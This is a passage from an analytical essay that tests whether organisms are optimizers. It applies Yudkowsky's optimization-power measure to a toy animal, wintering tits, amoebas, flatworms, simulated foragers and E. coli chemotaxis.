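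The table gives the score for survival under several assumptions. In the fifth row, the default animal never takes an action that would kill it immediately, though it may still sing at the start of a pair and die on the next step.

| Case | Default chance of survival | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, three equally likely actions | 1 in 3.4 million | 21.7 bits |
| 40 steps, three equally likely actions | 1 in 11.6 trillion | 43.4 bits |
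| 20 steps, ten equally likely actions, eight useless | 1 in 98 quadrillion | 56.4 bits |
| 20 steps, eating and warming only | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 20 steps, three actions, never an immediately fatal one | 1 in 58 | 5.8 bits |
| Dormant spore | Certain | 0 bits |

The viable fraction for an animal that behaves in exactly the same way is anywhere from one in 98 quadrillion to one in 58, depending on the default. A statement such as "only one sequence in a trillion would keep it alive" therefore means very little unless the speaker specifies the default.

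The gap between the score for surviving and the maximum score is more stable than either score. Adding seven useless actions raises the maximum to 66.4 bits and the survival score to 56.4, but the gap is still 10 bits because it reflects the number of ways to survive, which extra ways of dying don't change. A defender of the claim that organisms optimize weakly would do better to estimate this gap than the total score.

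### A blind animal and a sensing one

One version of the toy animal senses nothing, and eats on odd steps and warms itself on even ones. Another senses its energy and warmth and raises whichever is lower, eating if they are equal. If nothing disturbs them, both produce the same sequence of actions, so both score 21.7 bits.

Now suppose something swaps energy and warmth just after the first meal, so energy drops from 3 to 1 and warmth rises from 1 to 3. The blind animal warms itself as usual, which takes energy to 0 and warmth to 4, and it dies. The sensing animal detects that energy is low and eats, which brings both back to 2.

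Flint's definition distinguishes the sensing animal from the blind one because it requires recovery from disturbances. Yudkowsky's formula can do so only if the disturbances are part of the situation the animals face. Suppose a coin toss in the middle of every pair decides whether the variables swap. An animal acting at random has the same chance of surviving as before, since one of its three actions will still be right. The sensing animal always survives. The blind animal now has a one in two chance of surviving each pair, so its chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024, and no other fixed sequence would do better.

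The advantage of sensing is thus a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. The sensing animal also has to learn 10 bits, one in each pair, to know which variable is low. This match is an instance of a more general relationship that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd studied in a 2004 paper on control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains that they compared how well "blind" and "sighted" controllers reduce entropy, and expressed the difference in terms of the information that the controller shares with its environment.

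A high score is therefore good evidence that behaviour isn't random, but poor evidence about what produces it. Yudkowsky treats a very improbable result as strong evidence of an optimizer, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the result would be if there were an optimizer. If every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits would be evidence that no optimizer was present. In the undisturbed world, the blind animal and the sensing animal were both certain to survive, so an observer can't tell them apart by their survival and would have to disturb them.

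### What would have happened otherwise?

The default distribution is supposed to describe the world without the optimizer. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair admitted that he couldn't work out how to specify this. It could mean that the matter making up the optimizer is gone, that the matter is there but not acting, or that the optimizer never existed. The second option also requires deciding what counts as not acting.

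These questions are especially awkward for organisms. If the toy animal is removed, it has no energy or warmth to measure. If it is present but idle, and idleness counts as "something else", it dies on the second step, so the default probability of survival is zero and the score is infinite. The 21.7-bit figure comes from a third option, which keeps the body but replaces the animal's choices with random ones.

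A commenter on Altair's post argued for this third option in general, on the grounds that it separates optimizing from physical strength. If an injury outside the brain has paralysed a person's arm, no signal from the brain, random or not, will raise it, so the person doesn't count as a weaker optimizer for failing to raise it.

Altair doubted that random behaviour was the right baseline, for several reasons. Some of the processes he wanted to measure, such as forest fires and natural selection, have no clear set of outputs to randomize. Giving every output the same probability also needs a justification. And random outputs can be much more destructive than none. For example, a car will hit things if its controls move at random but will do no harm if nobody touches them.

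Unlike the car, the toy animal does better acting at random than staying still, since random behaviour has at least some chance of keeping it alive. Real animals may resemble either the car or the toy, depending on the period considered. A tit that sits still for a minute is probably safer than one that flaps about at random, but a tit that sits still for a week in January will starve.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* drew a longer dispute about the same problem, in which one commenter called working out the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". A taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, so getting one in the desert should count as more bits. But working out how much less likely requires already knowing what makes some things harder to get than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to show.

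In reply, one of the post's co-authors gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Anyone who dislikes reasoning about what would have happened can instead run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens each time.

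This answer works well for the robot because the robot is separate from the room. An animal that keeps itself alive is both the optimizer and the thing being optimized, so an experimenter can't remove the animal and see whether it survives. The experimenter would have to remove the control and leave the body, for instance by replacing the brain's signals with noise. But the body also does a lot of the controlling. In the toy model, a meal always adds 1 to energy, so digestion works perfectly even in the "unoptimized" animal. If the default had also randomized digestion, the animal's chance of survival would have been far smaller.

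The essay *Meaning and Agency*, which a commenter on *Optimisation measures* quotes at length, describes a general difficulty in constructing the baseline. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each intersection, but this doesn't match Yudkowsky's actual beliefs, because he expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is trying to get there and keep everything else he knows. Doing that in general seems to require already knowing where the agent is. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking an agent one has already found than for finding agents.

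The numbered argument uses the measure in the second way. Its premise is that survival is improbable, and its conclusion is that organisms are optimizers. If the critics are right, whoever chose the default had to decide beforehand which parts of the bird were optimizing.

### Whether the score depends on what the observer knows

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the same worry that Filan had about reading a program's source code, objecting that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

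One reply was that this misreads the measure, which is how surprised an observer would be if they assumed that no optimizer was present. An observer who knows that there is one won't be surprised, but that doesn't affect the calculation. The reply also included a distinction between measuring optimization and defining it. Every object has a length, and a longer object is in one sense more of an object, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length.

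The robot example supports the reply by showing that more knowledge can raise the score as well as lower it. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the room's default chance of being tidy falls below 1 in 2,048 and the robot's score goes up. A biologist who discovers that the toy animal always alternates its actions learns nothing about how an animal acting at random would fare, so the score remains 21.7 bits.

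One critic still objected that the world only goes one way. If the robot cleans the room, worlds where it fails to do so exist only in someone's mind, which would make optimization power a fact about people's beliefs rather than about robots. The co-author wasn't convinced, answering that this would count against every definition that refers to what might have happened. The reply seems right, since few people would deny that a vaccine prevented an infection just because the infection never occurred.

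The default should include what we know about the surroundings but not what we know about the optimizer, and with an animal it is often unclear which of the two a fact describes. Suppose the biologist finds that the toy animal has a reflex that blocks any immediately fatal action. If the reflex is part of the optimizer, the score remains 21.7 bits. If it is part of how the body is built, the default animal has it too, and the score falls to 5.8 bits.

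In *Draft introduction to optimization*, Altair accepts this kind of relativity. In his example, space probes land on a planet hidden by cloud and gather in a few places because they roll to the bottom of craters. This is mysterious only to observers who can't see the craters. He says there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, and that the right default depends on what one wants to measure against.

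Yudkowsky describes a related bias, in which people judge solutions against their own ability instead of against random noise. A solution that a person can see without effort seems probable, and so doesn't seem to count for much, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. Anyone reading the rules of the toy animal will quickly see that it should raise the lower variable, so its survival seems to count for almost nothing. Some people find it obvious that every organism is an optimizer and others find it absurd, perhaps because the first group compares a bird with random twitching and the second compares it with what any sensible creature would do.

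### Results without regard to method

The commenter who compared tacos in Berkeley and in the desert also called Yudkowsky's measure "behaviorist", because it depends on the outcome and not on how the system got there. If one button brought about the best possible world and another beside it produced a taco, the measure would give a vastly higher score for pressing the first, although both are equally easy to press. The commenter was also reluctant to credit someone with great optimization power for being perfectly happy watching television at home.

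Yudkowsky intended the measure not to depend on how the optimizer searches. In the comments on his post, someone compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a range. The second seems to need a better optimizer, even if a random point is equally unlikely to be the top in both cases. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, because difficulty depends on who is searching. A problem that is trivial for one kind of mind can be too hard for another. He would define impressiveness separately, as a more complicated notion built on optimization power.

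The number of bits therefore doesn't show whether organisms achieve improbable results by choosing, which is what critics most dispute. Many of them accept that birds achieve such results.

A measure that uses only the order of the outcomes can also reward recklessness. *Optimisation measures* gives an example with three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of one third. For a bird, these could be death, survival in poor condition and survival in good condition. A cautious bird that is certain to survive in poor condition has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A reckless bird with an even chance of death or good condition counts as the better optimizer, with an average score of 0.79 bits, even though its expected value is only 2.

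The same essay describes an alternative from Scott Garrabrant that avoids this. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, and gives credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced an equally good result on average, so wasted effort earns nothing. Under the essay's version, if survival is worth 1 and death 0, an animal that survives 99% of the time scores about 6.6 bits whether its default chance of survival was one in a million or one in a trillion. The score depends almost entirely on reliability and hardly at all on how small the target is. The numbered argument is based on how improbable an optimizer's success was, so it couldn't use this measure without changing premise 4.

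### Power and pressure

People often say "optimization power" when they mean effort. *What is optimization power, formally?* criticizes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for relying on the term without properly defining it. The post adds that informal discussions are mostly about speed and computing capacity, while the proposed formulas leave out how much computation a problem takes. Yudkowsky's formula measures only how improbable the result was, not the effort, or optimization pressure, behind it.

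The toy animal shows how far apart the two can be. Imagine three ways of finding a viable sequence of 20 steps:

- Generate complete sequences at random and test each one. This takes about 3.4 million attempts on average.
- Look two steps ahead. There are nine possible pairs of actions, and the searcher has to examine them ten times, which makes 90 checks at most.
- Follow the rule "eat, then warm". This takes no search at all.

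All three produce a result of 21.7 bits, so the improbability of a bird's survival does not show that the bird is doing a lot of searching.

Several early readers thought the measure was missing something important. One pointed out that if the number of trials, the time and the resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. In his earlier post *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, which he regards as a measure of intelligence. By this standard evolution is stupid because it needs vastly more time and material than human engineers do, even though they can't yet build a butterfly.

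In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a participant replied that the measure already accounts implicitly for resources such as memory and computing time. This is true if using those resources affects the outcome. Suppose the toy animal has to plan before it acts, and planning counts as "something else". If it spends two steps planning, it dies, and its score reflects that. But if planning takes no time, an animal that examines all 3.5 billion sequences before every meal gets the same score as one that examines none.

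The total also depends on how often we count the same effort. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, whereas the machine had to optimize each game separately. People who see that a simple program solves many problems tend to give it no more credit in total than they would give for writing the program. If we count every step, the blind animal earns more bits for as long as it lives, but if we count as Deep Blue's programmers would, it deserves credit only for a three-word rule. Whatever search produced that rule ended before the animal took its first step.

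## How tight the limits on survival are in real organisms

The toy animal dies within a step of its first mistake. Real organisms usually have more room for error, though how much varies greatly between species and seasons. If they have a lot of room, premise 2 is doubtful, because it says that only a tiny fraction of what an organism could do would keep it alive. Premise 3 says that organisms reliably find that fraction, which is doubtful if most of them die anyway.

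### Birds in winter

A blue tit in a northern winter can survive about one day without food, because it gets most of the fuel it burns overnight from what it ate that day. Foraging longer to avoid starving also increases its risk of being caught by a hawk.

Biologists study this trade-off with state-based models, developed in the 1980s by Alasdair Houston and John McNamara and by Marc Mangel and Colin Clark. Such a model tracks the animal's state, usually its energy reserves. Each action changes the reserves and carries some risk of death, so the best action depends on how much the animal has stored and how much time is left. Brodin's model of the wintering tit is one example.

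A small example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a bird is one meal short of what it needs for the night and has four periods of daylight left. In each period it has three options:

- Forage boldly, with an 80% chance of finding the meal and a 1% chance that a hawk kills it.
- Forage cautiously, with a 50% chance of the meal and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Rest, which is safe but gains nothing.

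In the last period, a bird that is still short of food should forage boldly, which gives it a 79% chance of surviving the night. Cautious foraging gives it a 50% chance, and resting gives it none. Working backwards from there shows that bold foraging is also best with two or three periods left. With four left, cautious foraging is slightly better, because a bird that finds nothing still has time to be bold later. Without hawks, the bird should forage boldly from the start.

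The table compares this best policy with two others, assuming that the bird faces the same afternoon a hundred times in a winter.

| Policy | Survives one day | Survives 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the three options at random | 88.3% | 1 in 256,000 |
| Forage boldly until full, then rest | 98.6% | 24% |
| Best policy | 98.9% | 33% |

Premise 2 holds for this bird over a winter, but not over an afternoon. A bird that acts at random usually survives the day, but its daily chances multiply over the winter, as they did for the toy animal. The crude rule in the second row makes the bird about 60,000 times more likely to survive the winter than random behaviour does, and the best policy raises that chance by only another third. If real birds face roughly similar odds, a bird could do far better than chance with a rule hardly more complicated than "eat until full".

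### Amoebas and flatworms against a random walk

*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) estimates how much better than chance two organisms search. It divides the expected effort of a blind random search by the effort of the organism's own search and takes the base-10 logarithm, called *K*. A *K* of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means its search takes a tenth as much effort. The blind search must have the same possible moves and physical constraints as the organism, so that *K* measures only the advantage of a better search.

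The first organism is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that navigates by following a chemical called cyclic AMP. Suppose it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, to reach food. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate from measurements of how undirected cells wander that a blind cell would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, or roughly four to five and a half hours. A cell that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster and gives a *K* of about 2.2 to 2.3. Another standard formula for the random walk would halve the blind cell's time but lower *K* only to about 1.9 or 2.0, so *K* doesn't depend much on which formula is used.

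This is good evidence that the amoeba's steering is useful, but it doesn't show that the limits on survival are tight. *K* compares the efficiency of two searches, whereas premise 2 is about the chance of survival. The blind amoeba would still reach the food the same day, and whether it would starve first depends on how long it can go without eating, which *K* doesn't measure.

The other organism is the planarian *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In an experiment that Chis-Ciure and Levin analyse, water containing barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the poison, although planarians would not typically have encountered it during their evolution. Around 2,700 gene transcripts, about 2% of the total, had changed their level of activity.

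The paper models a blind search by assuming that tolerance requires changing just ten of those 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, which gives a *K* of about 21, or 70 bits.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline very conservative. It is conservative in one respect, because the blind search is already restricted to the 2,700 transcripts, out of about 138,000, that it needs to work on. But the calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that nine correct changes are worth no more than none. If a billion combinations would work, *K* would fall from 21 to 12. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves warn that *K* is only as good as the random search behind it, and that an unfairly handicapped search makes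 the organism look too intelligent. The amoeba's baseline is fairly secure because it comes from measured movement, but the worm's comes from a guess about which combinations would have saved it, so its 70 bits are weak support for premise 2.

### Scrambling what an organism knows

Another way to test the limits is to leave an organism's body alone and break the link between its behaviour and its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure the effect by scrambling some or all of the information a system has about its environment and calculating how much worse it then is at continuing to exist. They define the system's semantic information as the smallest amount of information that leaves its prospects unchanged.

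One example is a bird that has hidden food around a forest and remembers where. If someone moved such birds to random forests, their memories would be useless and more of them would die within the year. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble in a year. Hurricanes need a constant supply of energy from warm oceans, but moving one to a different stretch of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference over the next hour. How much being moved affects survival seems a better way to separate organisms from other durable things than how long they last.

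They also give a numerical example. Food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat from one place away, so it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

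Scrambling all of the agent's information lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits. The drop is this large because Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability by how few states a system is likely to be in, and a dead agent in their model could be in a huge number of states. Even a small added risk of death therefore lowers viability by many bits. An agent that knew nothing would still have the food within reach at least three times in five. With that agent as the default, eating would score at most 0.74 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Of the two figures, only the second measures how improbable success would have been, which is what premise 2 requires.

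### How much accuracy a forager needs

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager on a flat square. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate and travels in a straight line until it detects food. It then turns towards the food and collects it when it gets close enough. The researchers added errors to the direction of its turns and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error.

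Small aiming errors hardly shortened the forager's life. With a detection range four times its collecting range, it still collects every item it aims at if its aim is off by no more than about 14.5 degrees, though it sometimes has to travel slightly further. Larger errors make it miss, and its expected lifetime then drops sharply. It therefore needs about 3.6 bits of information each time it detects food, and greater accuracy barely extends its life. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two ranges, not on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It was also the same for every search pattern tested, including random wandering between meals.

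A completely blind forager's expected lifetime depends on how much food there is. Sowinski and colleagues derive a formula for this lifetime that agrees closely with their simulations. At the settings for their main result, a blind forager that starts with half its maximum energy lives about 1.7 times as long as it would with no food at all, because it runs into some food by accident. If food appeared two and a half times as fast, the formula predicts that the same forager, with no change in its body or behaviour, would be effectively immortal. The size of the viable fraction therefore depends on the environment as well as the animal, which a claim about "organisms" in general leaves out.

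Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, found something similar with a simulated bacterium on a grid of 100 squares. The bacterium loses weight at every step, gains some when it lands on food, and dies when its weight reaches zero. It steers as a real bacterium does, by trying a direction and turning if the food thins out. It can normally count up to nine items nearby, and the researchers lowered that limit in stages. They also tested a bacterium that never moved.

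A bacterium that could count up to four food items survived almost as often as one that could count up to nine. When food was scarcest, counting to three was enough to keep the survival rate within 10% of the maximum, probably because the bacterium seldom met more than a few items at once. But information also mattered most when food was scarce. The survival rate then rose roughly in proportion to the information used, whereas in richer surroundings it levelled off. A bacterium that sensed nothing and always moved at random survived less often than one with working senses, but more often than one that stayed still.

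These models support a moderate form of premise 2. In all of them, behaviour that ignores the surroundings makes death more likely, but rough information is nearly as good as perfect information. Because the researchers chose how plentiful food would be in their simulations, the results show how the limits can vary, but not how tight they are for any wild animal. The measure also applies beyond individual organisms. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, reports similar thresholds in Daisyworld, a model in which living things and their planet regulate conditions together.

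### Creatures with no senses

The strongest case for loose limits comes from simulated creatures that sense nothing. *The blind breeding the blind* (Todd, Wilson and colleagues, 1994) puts them on a 64-by-64 grid with food growing on some of the squares. At every step, a creature moves in one of four directions, eats, splits in two, or sits still. It has no memory and can't detect food, other creatures or its own hunger. Each creature chooses among these seven actions at random, with a fixed probability for each.

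Every action uses energy, and a creature that runs out dies. When a creature splits, the two halves share its energy and the new creature inherits its probabilities, with occasional random changes. Each run begins with 500 creatures whose probabilities are random. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of settings, varying how much of the grid could grow food, how quickly eaten food grew back, and how much energy moving used.

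In a typical run, the population rose to 1,645 in seven steps because many of the creatures were very likely to split. Most of these creatures soon ran out of energy, and the population fell to about 300 before settling at around 1,600. By the end of the run, creatures spent about 83% of their time trying to eat, 14% moving and only 0.17% splitting. Most had no chance of splitting, and Todd and colleagues describe them as effectively immortal because only starvation could kill them.

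The creatures' behaviour also came to suit their world. They spent more of their time moving where food took longer to grow back. Many specialized in turning right or in turning left, so that four moves brought them back to where they had started. Others always turned round, which took them back in two. The share of the population that used only the four-move loops was 14% when food returned after 2 steps and 40% when it took 12. The loops acted as a crude clock, bringing a creature back to a square around the time its food had regrown. The researchers hadn't expected such simple creatures to keep time.

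So a creature can survive, and behave in a way that fits its surroundings, without responding to anything. But most random behaviour is still fatal in these worlds, and the survivors live because they eat, move and split in the right proportions. In the typical run, a full meal gave 7.5 units of energy, each action used 0.5, and food covered at most 40% of the squares. A creature that chose all seven actions equally often would gain about 0.43 units per step, less than it used, and would lose half its energy whenever it split.

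The simulated worlds are also very easy to survive in. One meal provides enough energy for 15 actions, and there are no predators or cold nights. Todd and colleagues say that the method works only if the world is "generous and benign enough", and they doubt that anything alive today could live this way. They point out that even plants have more senses than the simulated creatures. The simulation shows that tight limits aren't a logical requirement of being alive, but it isn't evidence about tits or bacteria.

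### Many ways to stay alive

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argue more generally that the limits are loose. In their view, natural selection removes what can't survive and reproduce, but it leaves very many paths open and doesn't determine what the survivors must be like. They call the result natural drift, because a lineage can wander within those limits.

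Premise 2 can be true even if many paths remain open, as Varela and his co-authors say, because a tiny fraction of a huge number can itself be huge. With the six behaviours and five-minute steps of Brodin's model, a tit has about 10²²⁴ possible sequences of behaviour in a single day. If only one in 10²⁰ of them kept the bird alive, that would still leave around 10²⁰⁴.

Natural drift is more of a problem for anyone who thinks the limits on survival explain the details of what organisms do. If 10²⁰⁴ sequences would all keep a tit alive through the day, its need to survive can't explain why it followed one rather than another. That need also gives no reason to expect the bird to have found a particularly good one.

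Premise 2 has little bearing on some organisms because they do so little. An adult barnacle stays attached to one spot for life, and it survives mostly because of its shell, its internal chemistry and the water that brings it food. Dormant seeds and spores do even less. They resemble the rocks in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, because moving a dry seed from one dry shelf to another barely affects its chances of surviving the year.

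A defender of the argument could reply that chemical processes inside a barnacle or a seed count as actions too, and that most random changes to them would be fatal. That may well be true of a barnacle, but the reply is weaker for a dormant seed, which has almost shut down its chemistry. The conclusion that *all* organisms are optimizers therefore probably needs an exception for dormant ones. The exception is small, because a seed must eventually start growing to reproduce, and doing so in the wrong season can kill it.

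### Species that lay millions of eggs

A different problem with premise 3 is that it would be strange to say some animals "reliably" stay viable. Some fish and many marine invertebrates produce millions of eggs, and almost all of the young die. If a female lays two million eggs in her lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average two survive to replace her and her mate, so each has a one in a million chance.

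One answer is to measure survival over a shorter period. A one-in-a-million chance of surviving a year averages about 96% per day, so even these animals usually survive a given day. But both premises must be tested over the same period, and a longer period strengthens premise 2, as the tit example showed, while weakening premise 3. For a tit in winter, both premises may hold over a hundred days, since a random bird would almost certainly die in that time and a competent one has a fair chance of surviving. For a newly hatched fish that drifts with the currents, there may be no period over which both hold.

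Another answer is to compare the young fish with one that acts at random, as the argument does with the tit. Suppose a fish that behaves normally has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving and one that acts at random has a one-in-ten-million chance, so that normal behaviour makes survival ten times more likely. On Yudkowsky's measure, any fish that survives scores about 23 bits, but its behaviour accounts for only 3.3 of them and luck accounts for the rest.

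This is why premise 3 needs the word "reliably". Without it, a lottery winner would count as a powerful optimizer. In species like these, the premise is more plausible for adults than for newly hatched young, although some of the adults' apparent competence may only reflect the fact that they are the few that survived. Premise 3 could be weakened to say that organisms do better than chance at staying alive. That is probably true even of young fish, but it is a much weaker claim, and it would make them optimizers only to a very small degree.

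### Why a small target can be easy to find

The toy animal could survive easily even though its viable fraction was tiny. The same can be true of real organisms if the sequences that work resemble one another, because an organism then doesn't have to pick a whole sequence blindly from all the possible ones.

Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that a useful protein can arise from a slightly different one that already works. Creationists overlook this when they conclude, from how few of the possible proteins do anything useful, that evolution could never have found those few. Gyges says the number of possibilities doesn't matter if small changes can lead to steady improvement. For example, the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Producing either from scratch by chance would be almost impossible, but getting one from the other is fairly easy.

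If the ten changes the flatworm needs are useful only all together, a blind search has to go through 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If each change helps a little by itself, the worm can test the 2,700 candidates separately and keep whatever helps, which its 100,000 stem cells could do within 30 hours. The viable fraction could be the same in both cases. Real genes often interact, so the real case probably falls somewhere between these two, and we can't tell how hard the worm's problem was until someone finds out where.

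Organisms use the same kind of structure when they look for food. According to Hein (2016), bacteria, white blood cells, fruit flies, mice and schools of fish all search by following gradients. They detect differences in the strength or timing of a signal between places and change how they move. To do this, the simulated bacterium has to remember only its previous count of food. It can search without considering a complete route because a position slightly nearer the food is usually slightly better. This makes premise 3 believable even for very simple organisms.

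Whether a viable sequence has others nearby depends on what counts as "nearby", though. In the toy animal's world, changing any single action in a viable sequence is fatal, so every viable sequence is isolated if neighbours must differ by one action. If neighbours can instead differ by the order of eating and warming within a pair, each viable sequence has ten. The problem is easy under either definition, since looking two steps ahead is enough.

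Hunger leaves a tit this kind of room for error. A bird that rests five minutes too long at noon can make up for it by foraging five minutes longer before dark, so many small variations on a viable day are also viable. Hawks leave it less room. A tit can learn from a near miss but not from being caught, so it needs some caution before the first attack.

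## How homeostasis works, and whether it needs a model of the world

An animal can correct an error only if its body detects the error and changes its response. Most homeostasis does this through a negative feedback loop. A sensor measures some quantity, the difference between the measurement and a target is the error, and an effector, such as a muscle or a gland, acts to reduce that error. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

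Frank (2022), in *Microbial Life History*, explains the advantage of feedback by imagining two ways of steering a car. In an open loop, the driver sees the road but not the car. She turns the wheel when the road bends, and if the steering is slightly off, the car ends up in a ditch. In a closed loop, she sees how far the car is from the road's direction and steers to reduce the error. She doesn't need to know why the car drifted or how the steering works. Feedback therefore lets a system do well with unreliable parts and little information, which suits living cells. But it can also make the system unstable. A driver who corrects too hard overshoots, corrects too hard again, and may lose control.

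### Body temperature

In mammals, nerve endings in the skin and internal organs sense temperature. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, combines their signals with readings from its own sensors and controls the tissues that warm or cool the body, as *Thermoregulatory Dysfunction in Parkinson’s Disease* describes. In the cold, blood vessels in the skin narrow to keep heat in, muscles shiver, and brown fat burns fuel for warmth. In the heat, the vessels widen and the skin sweats.

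The human body works best at a core temperature of 36.4–37.5 °C, according to *Hypothermia due to Antipsychotic Medication*. *Perioperative Hypothermia* reports that core temperature varies by about 1 °C with the time of day and the menstrual cycle, but otherwise stays within a few tenths of a degree. The temperature of the arms and legs varies much more, and they act as a buffer. Shivering and exercise can raise heat production by as much as 600%.

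The human body tolerates some cooling, but *Heat Stress and Kidney Injury* reports that the risk of multiple organ failure rises rapidly above 40.5 °C. That is only three degrees above the top of the normal range. The limits differ between species. A blue tit's normal daytime temperature, for example, would be dangerous for a person.

The automatic responses also have limits. During long exercise, blood flow to the skin stops increasing once core temperature reaches about 38 °C, and sweating then levels off. *Limitations to Thermoregulation and Acclimatization Challenge Human Adaptation to Global Warming* describes the discomfort and fatigue that follow as protective, because they make people avoid heat and produce less of it. *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation* calls behaviour the first line of defence in warm-blooded animals and treats shivering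 and brown fat as emergency measures that use a lot of energy. Putting on a sweater and shivering are both effector responses in the same loop.

### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no brain, but it can swim towards food. It alternates between "runs", when it swims roughly straight, and "tumbles", which turn it in a random new direction. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that the cell is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends reliably before random jostling turns it round. Instead, it compares the present with the recent past. If conditions are improving, it tends to run for longer before tumbling. This produces a random walk biased towards food, which biologists call chemotaxis.

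The comparison depends on an enzyme attached to the cell's receptors. When food molecules reach the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell is less likely to tumble. The activity drops within a fraction of a second, then climbs back over roughly ten seconds, even if the food concentration stays high. This return to the starting level is called adaptation. (The word has nothing to do here with traits that natural selection favours.)

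Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained the return as integral feedback, in which the correction depends on the sum of all past errors. The bacterium stores this sum as methyl groups, small chemical tags on its receptors that raise the enzyme's activity. In simplified form,

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*\* − *a*)

where *m* is the number of methyl groups, *a* is the enzyme's activity, *a*\* is its set point and *k* is a rate. While the activity is below the set point, methyl groups accumulate and push it up. They stop accumulating only when *a* equals *a*\*, so the activity returns exactly to its set point whatever the value of *k*. This accounts for a finding that Yi and colleagues set out to explain, which is that the bacterium adapts precisely even after dramatic changes in the amounts and reaction rates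 of the proteins involved.

Adaptation also makes the cell respond to changes in concentration rather than to the concentration itself. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* compares the loop to a differentiator, a device whose output follows the rate of change of its input. Because the receptors become less sensitive as food increases, the response depends on proportional change (*Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*). A rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

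So the loop regulates the enzyme's activity, not the food supply. The bacterium gets nearer to food because the correction is slow. The methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, and the difference between that and the present concentration affects when the cell tumbles.

### How little information is enough

A bacterium would need one bit of information per run, or about one bit per second, to be certain whether it is swimming towards food. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the cells get. They tracked cells swimming in gradients of a chemical attractant and separately recorded the enzyme's activity in cells held in place. The rate was 0.22*g*² bits per second, where *g* is the proportional change in concentration per millimetre. In the gradients they tested, that is between about 0.002 and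 0.035 bits per second.

A guess between two equally likely directions that is right 56% of the time carries about 0.01 bits, so a bacterium that gets 0.01 bits per run is wrong almost as often as it is right. But small biases add up over many runs. Mattingly and his co-authors also derived the maximum speed at which a cell can climb a gradient at a given information rate, and found that the cells reached about 66% of it.

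Food molecules arrive at random, which limits how much information about the gradient even a perfect sensor could get. The biophysicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria come close to this physical limit. The next study by Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), found that the cells capture at most about 1% of the available information in very shallow gradients, and around 10% in the steepest gradient tested. Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's own chemistry. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) used a different estimate and got a figure in reasonable agreement with 1%.

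*E. coli* thus uses the information it has well but collects very little of what is available. The maximum speed grows with the square root of the information, so a hundredfold increase would allow at most ten times the speed. In the simulations that Endres describes, an ideal cell climbed only a few times faster than a real one. He suggests that bacteria may not need more information, but adds that detailed mechanistic simulations should test the result because it relies mainly on information theory. Mattingly and his co-authors mention other possible reasons why the cells collect so little, including the resources that better sensing would require and the steep gradients that bacteria create when they migrate in groups, which even a poor sensor can follow well enough.

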